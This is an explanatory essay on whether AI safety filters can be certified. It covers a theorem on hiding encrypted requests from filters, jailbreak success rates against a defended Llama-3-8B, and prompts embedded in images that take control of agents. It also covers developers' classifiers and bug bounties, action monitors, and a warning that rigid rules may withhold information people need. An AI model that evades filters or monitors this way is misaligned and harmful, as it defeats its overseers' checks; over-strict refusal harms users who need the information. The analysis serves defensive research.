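The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a message, and that the filter runs much faster than the main model. It also requires a model built to perform the fourth step, because an ordinary model would respond to the innocent text without decoding the hidden request. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the result extends to much slower filters and needs only a weaker cryptographic assumption.

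Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but they argue that weaknesses that once looked artificial have caused real losses. Their example is a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, programs that handle cryptocurrency, in which the attacker stole over $60 million.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem for filters that read the model's answer. Such a filter can fail even if it runs for longer than the model itself. But they construct the definition of harm as well as the model, and under that definition an answer is harmful if a puzzle hidden in it decodes to something harmful. The theorem matters most where harm is that hard to recognize in practice. Their example is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

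The paper's theorems support the claim that no method of building efficient filters works for every possible model. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The theorems do not show that filters must fail on the models people use today. They also do not contradict the certificates for text filters, because those cover only prompts close to one that the filter already flags, and an encrypted request need not resemble the original.

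### The case for certificates

For attacks within its perturbation set, a certificate ends the cycle in which new attacks break old defenses, even if the attacker knows every detail of the system.

Tests cannot provide this assurance because their results depend heavily on how well researchers carry out the attack. Chen and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B while it was protected by a defense that blocks improbable wording, and varied one part of the attack at a time.

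| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete, up to 500 search steps | 99.3% |
| Complete, up to 100 steps | 88.0% |
| 100 steps, starting afresh for each request | 36.0% |
| 100 steps, with different tokens in the search and the final test | 9.3% |
| 100 steps, aimed at the model alone and ignoring the defense | 8.0% |

Even an extra space can cause the mismatch in the fourth row, because it changes how the software divides text into tokens. A developer who ran only one of the last two versions would conclude that the defense stops more than 90% of attacks. Certification does not have this weakness, because a poor proof gives a smaller certified distance and so understates robustness.

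Small changes are also a more realistic threat when the attacker is not the user. Someone who plants a picture on a website for an AI agent to read may need it to look normal to other visitors. Jain and colleagues describe attacks that embed commands in images or audio to take control of a model. A certificate with a large enough radius would cover nearly invisible versions of these attacks, but current radii are too small for most of them.

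Certificates are most useful for components with few possible decisions, such as a filter that triggers a fixed refusal or a robot with a short list of commands. Actions also allow a simpler kind of guarantee. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions if it can see and stop each action before a running program takes it. The monitor only has to block the deletion of a user's files when the program attempts it, not predict whether the program ever will.

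### What developers rely on

OpenAI and Anthropic describe using several layers of protection against misuse and testing them with attacks. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, uses safety classifiers, and later detects and disrupts misuse. In its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also claims that the model is more robust to jailbreaks in general, based on offline tests and attempts by staff and outsiders to break the safeguards.

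Anthropic runs classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5 to detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. It has published a list of the harms the classifiers are and are not designed to prevent, and a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One of the system cards, or reports, that Anthropic releases with its models covers tests with single requests and conversations, external red teaming, attackers who adapt to the defenses, and a live bug bounty.

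According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but Anthropic acknowledged that the UK government's AI safety institute had made early progress toward one. A security researcher quoted in the article warned that such results reflect only the moment of testing.

This evidence measures how often particular attacks failed, so none of it is a certificate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation in its alignment tests, stating that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

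These layers address some risks that certificates leave out. A typical certificate covers one input at a time, while OpenAI has worked on safeguards that use context from across conversations. OpenAI also applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers higher risk, which could help against someone who keeps trying new attacks.

The classifiers are probably the easiest layer to certify, although with current methods the guarantee would cover only small changes.

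### Specifying harm

Some researchers have proposed proofs about an AI system's effects instead of its response to small changes in its input. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes an approach with three components: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI system's actions, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

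In principle, such a proof could cover reworded requests and long conversations, because it would not depend on similarity to a known input. But it would need a formal definition of harm. Robustness certificates mostly don't need one, because they prove only that a decision stays the same.

Researchers can do part of the mathematics without settling the definition of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) treats harm as an event that either happens or does not, and derives cautious upper limits on its probability. The method works with many definitions of the event, but someone still has to supply one.

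Harm is easier to define for actions than for text. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of an AI agent's actions at a verified boundary, provided every external effect passes through that boundary. The proofs don't cover truthfulness, deception or manipulation, because these depend on what the output means. The same difficulty applies to dangerous instructions from a chatbot, which are text that the user may act on later.

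Ball and colleagues question whether a separate AI system could reliably recognize harm. They criticize a proposal by Bengio and colleagues to use a "Scientist AI", which makes predictions but pursues no goals, to check the actions of more powerful systems. They argue that sometimes an action's harm can only be judged by carrying it out. Their theorem supports this for a specially constructed definition of harm, but does not show how often this happens in practice.

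Even for finished answers, the definition of a successful attack can change the results considerably. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if GPT-5, as judge, rates the answer's harmfulness at least 4 out of 5. Ford and colleagues count any answer that a human rates above 1 out of 5. GPT-5's failure rate is 2% in Wang and colleagues' test and 15% in Ford and colleagues', while Claude Sonnet 4.5's is 9% and 11%. The two models therefore rank in opposite order on the two tests, although the different requests and judges may also contribute to this.

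A precise rule can also cause harm if it forbids the wrong things. Amer and colleagues warn that even a system that enforces its rule perfectly may withhold information people need to recognize a danger, find a remedy or challenge the rule itself.
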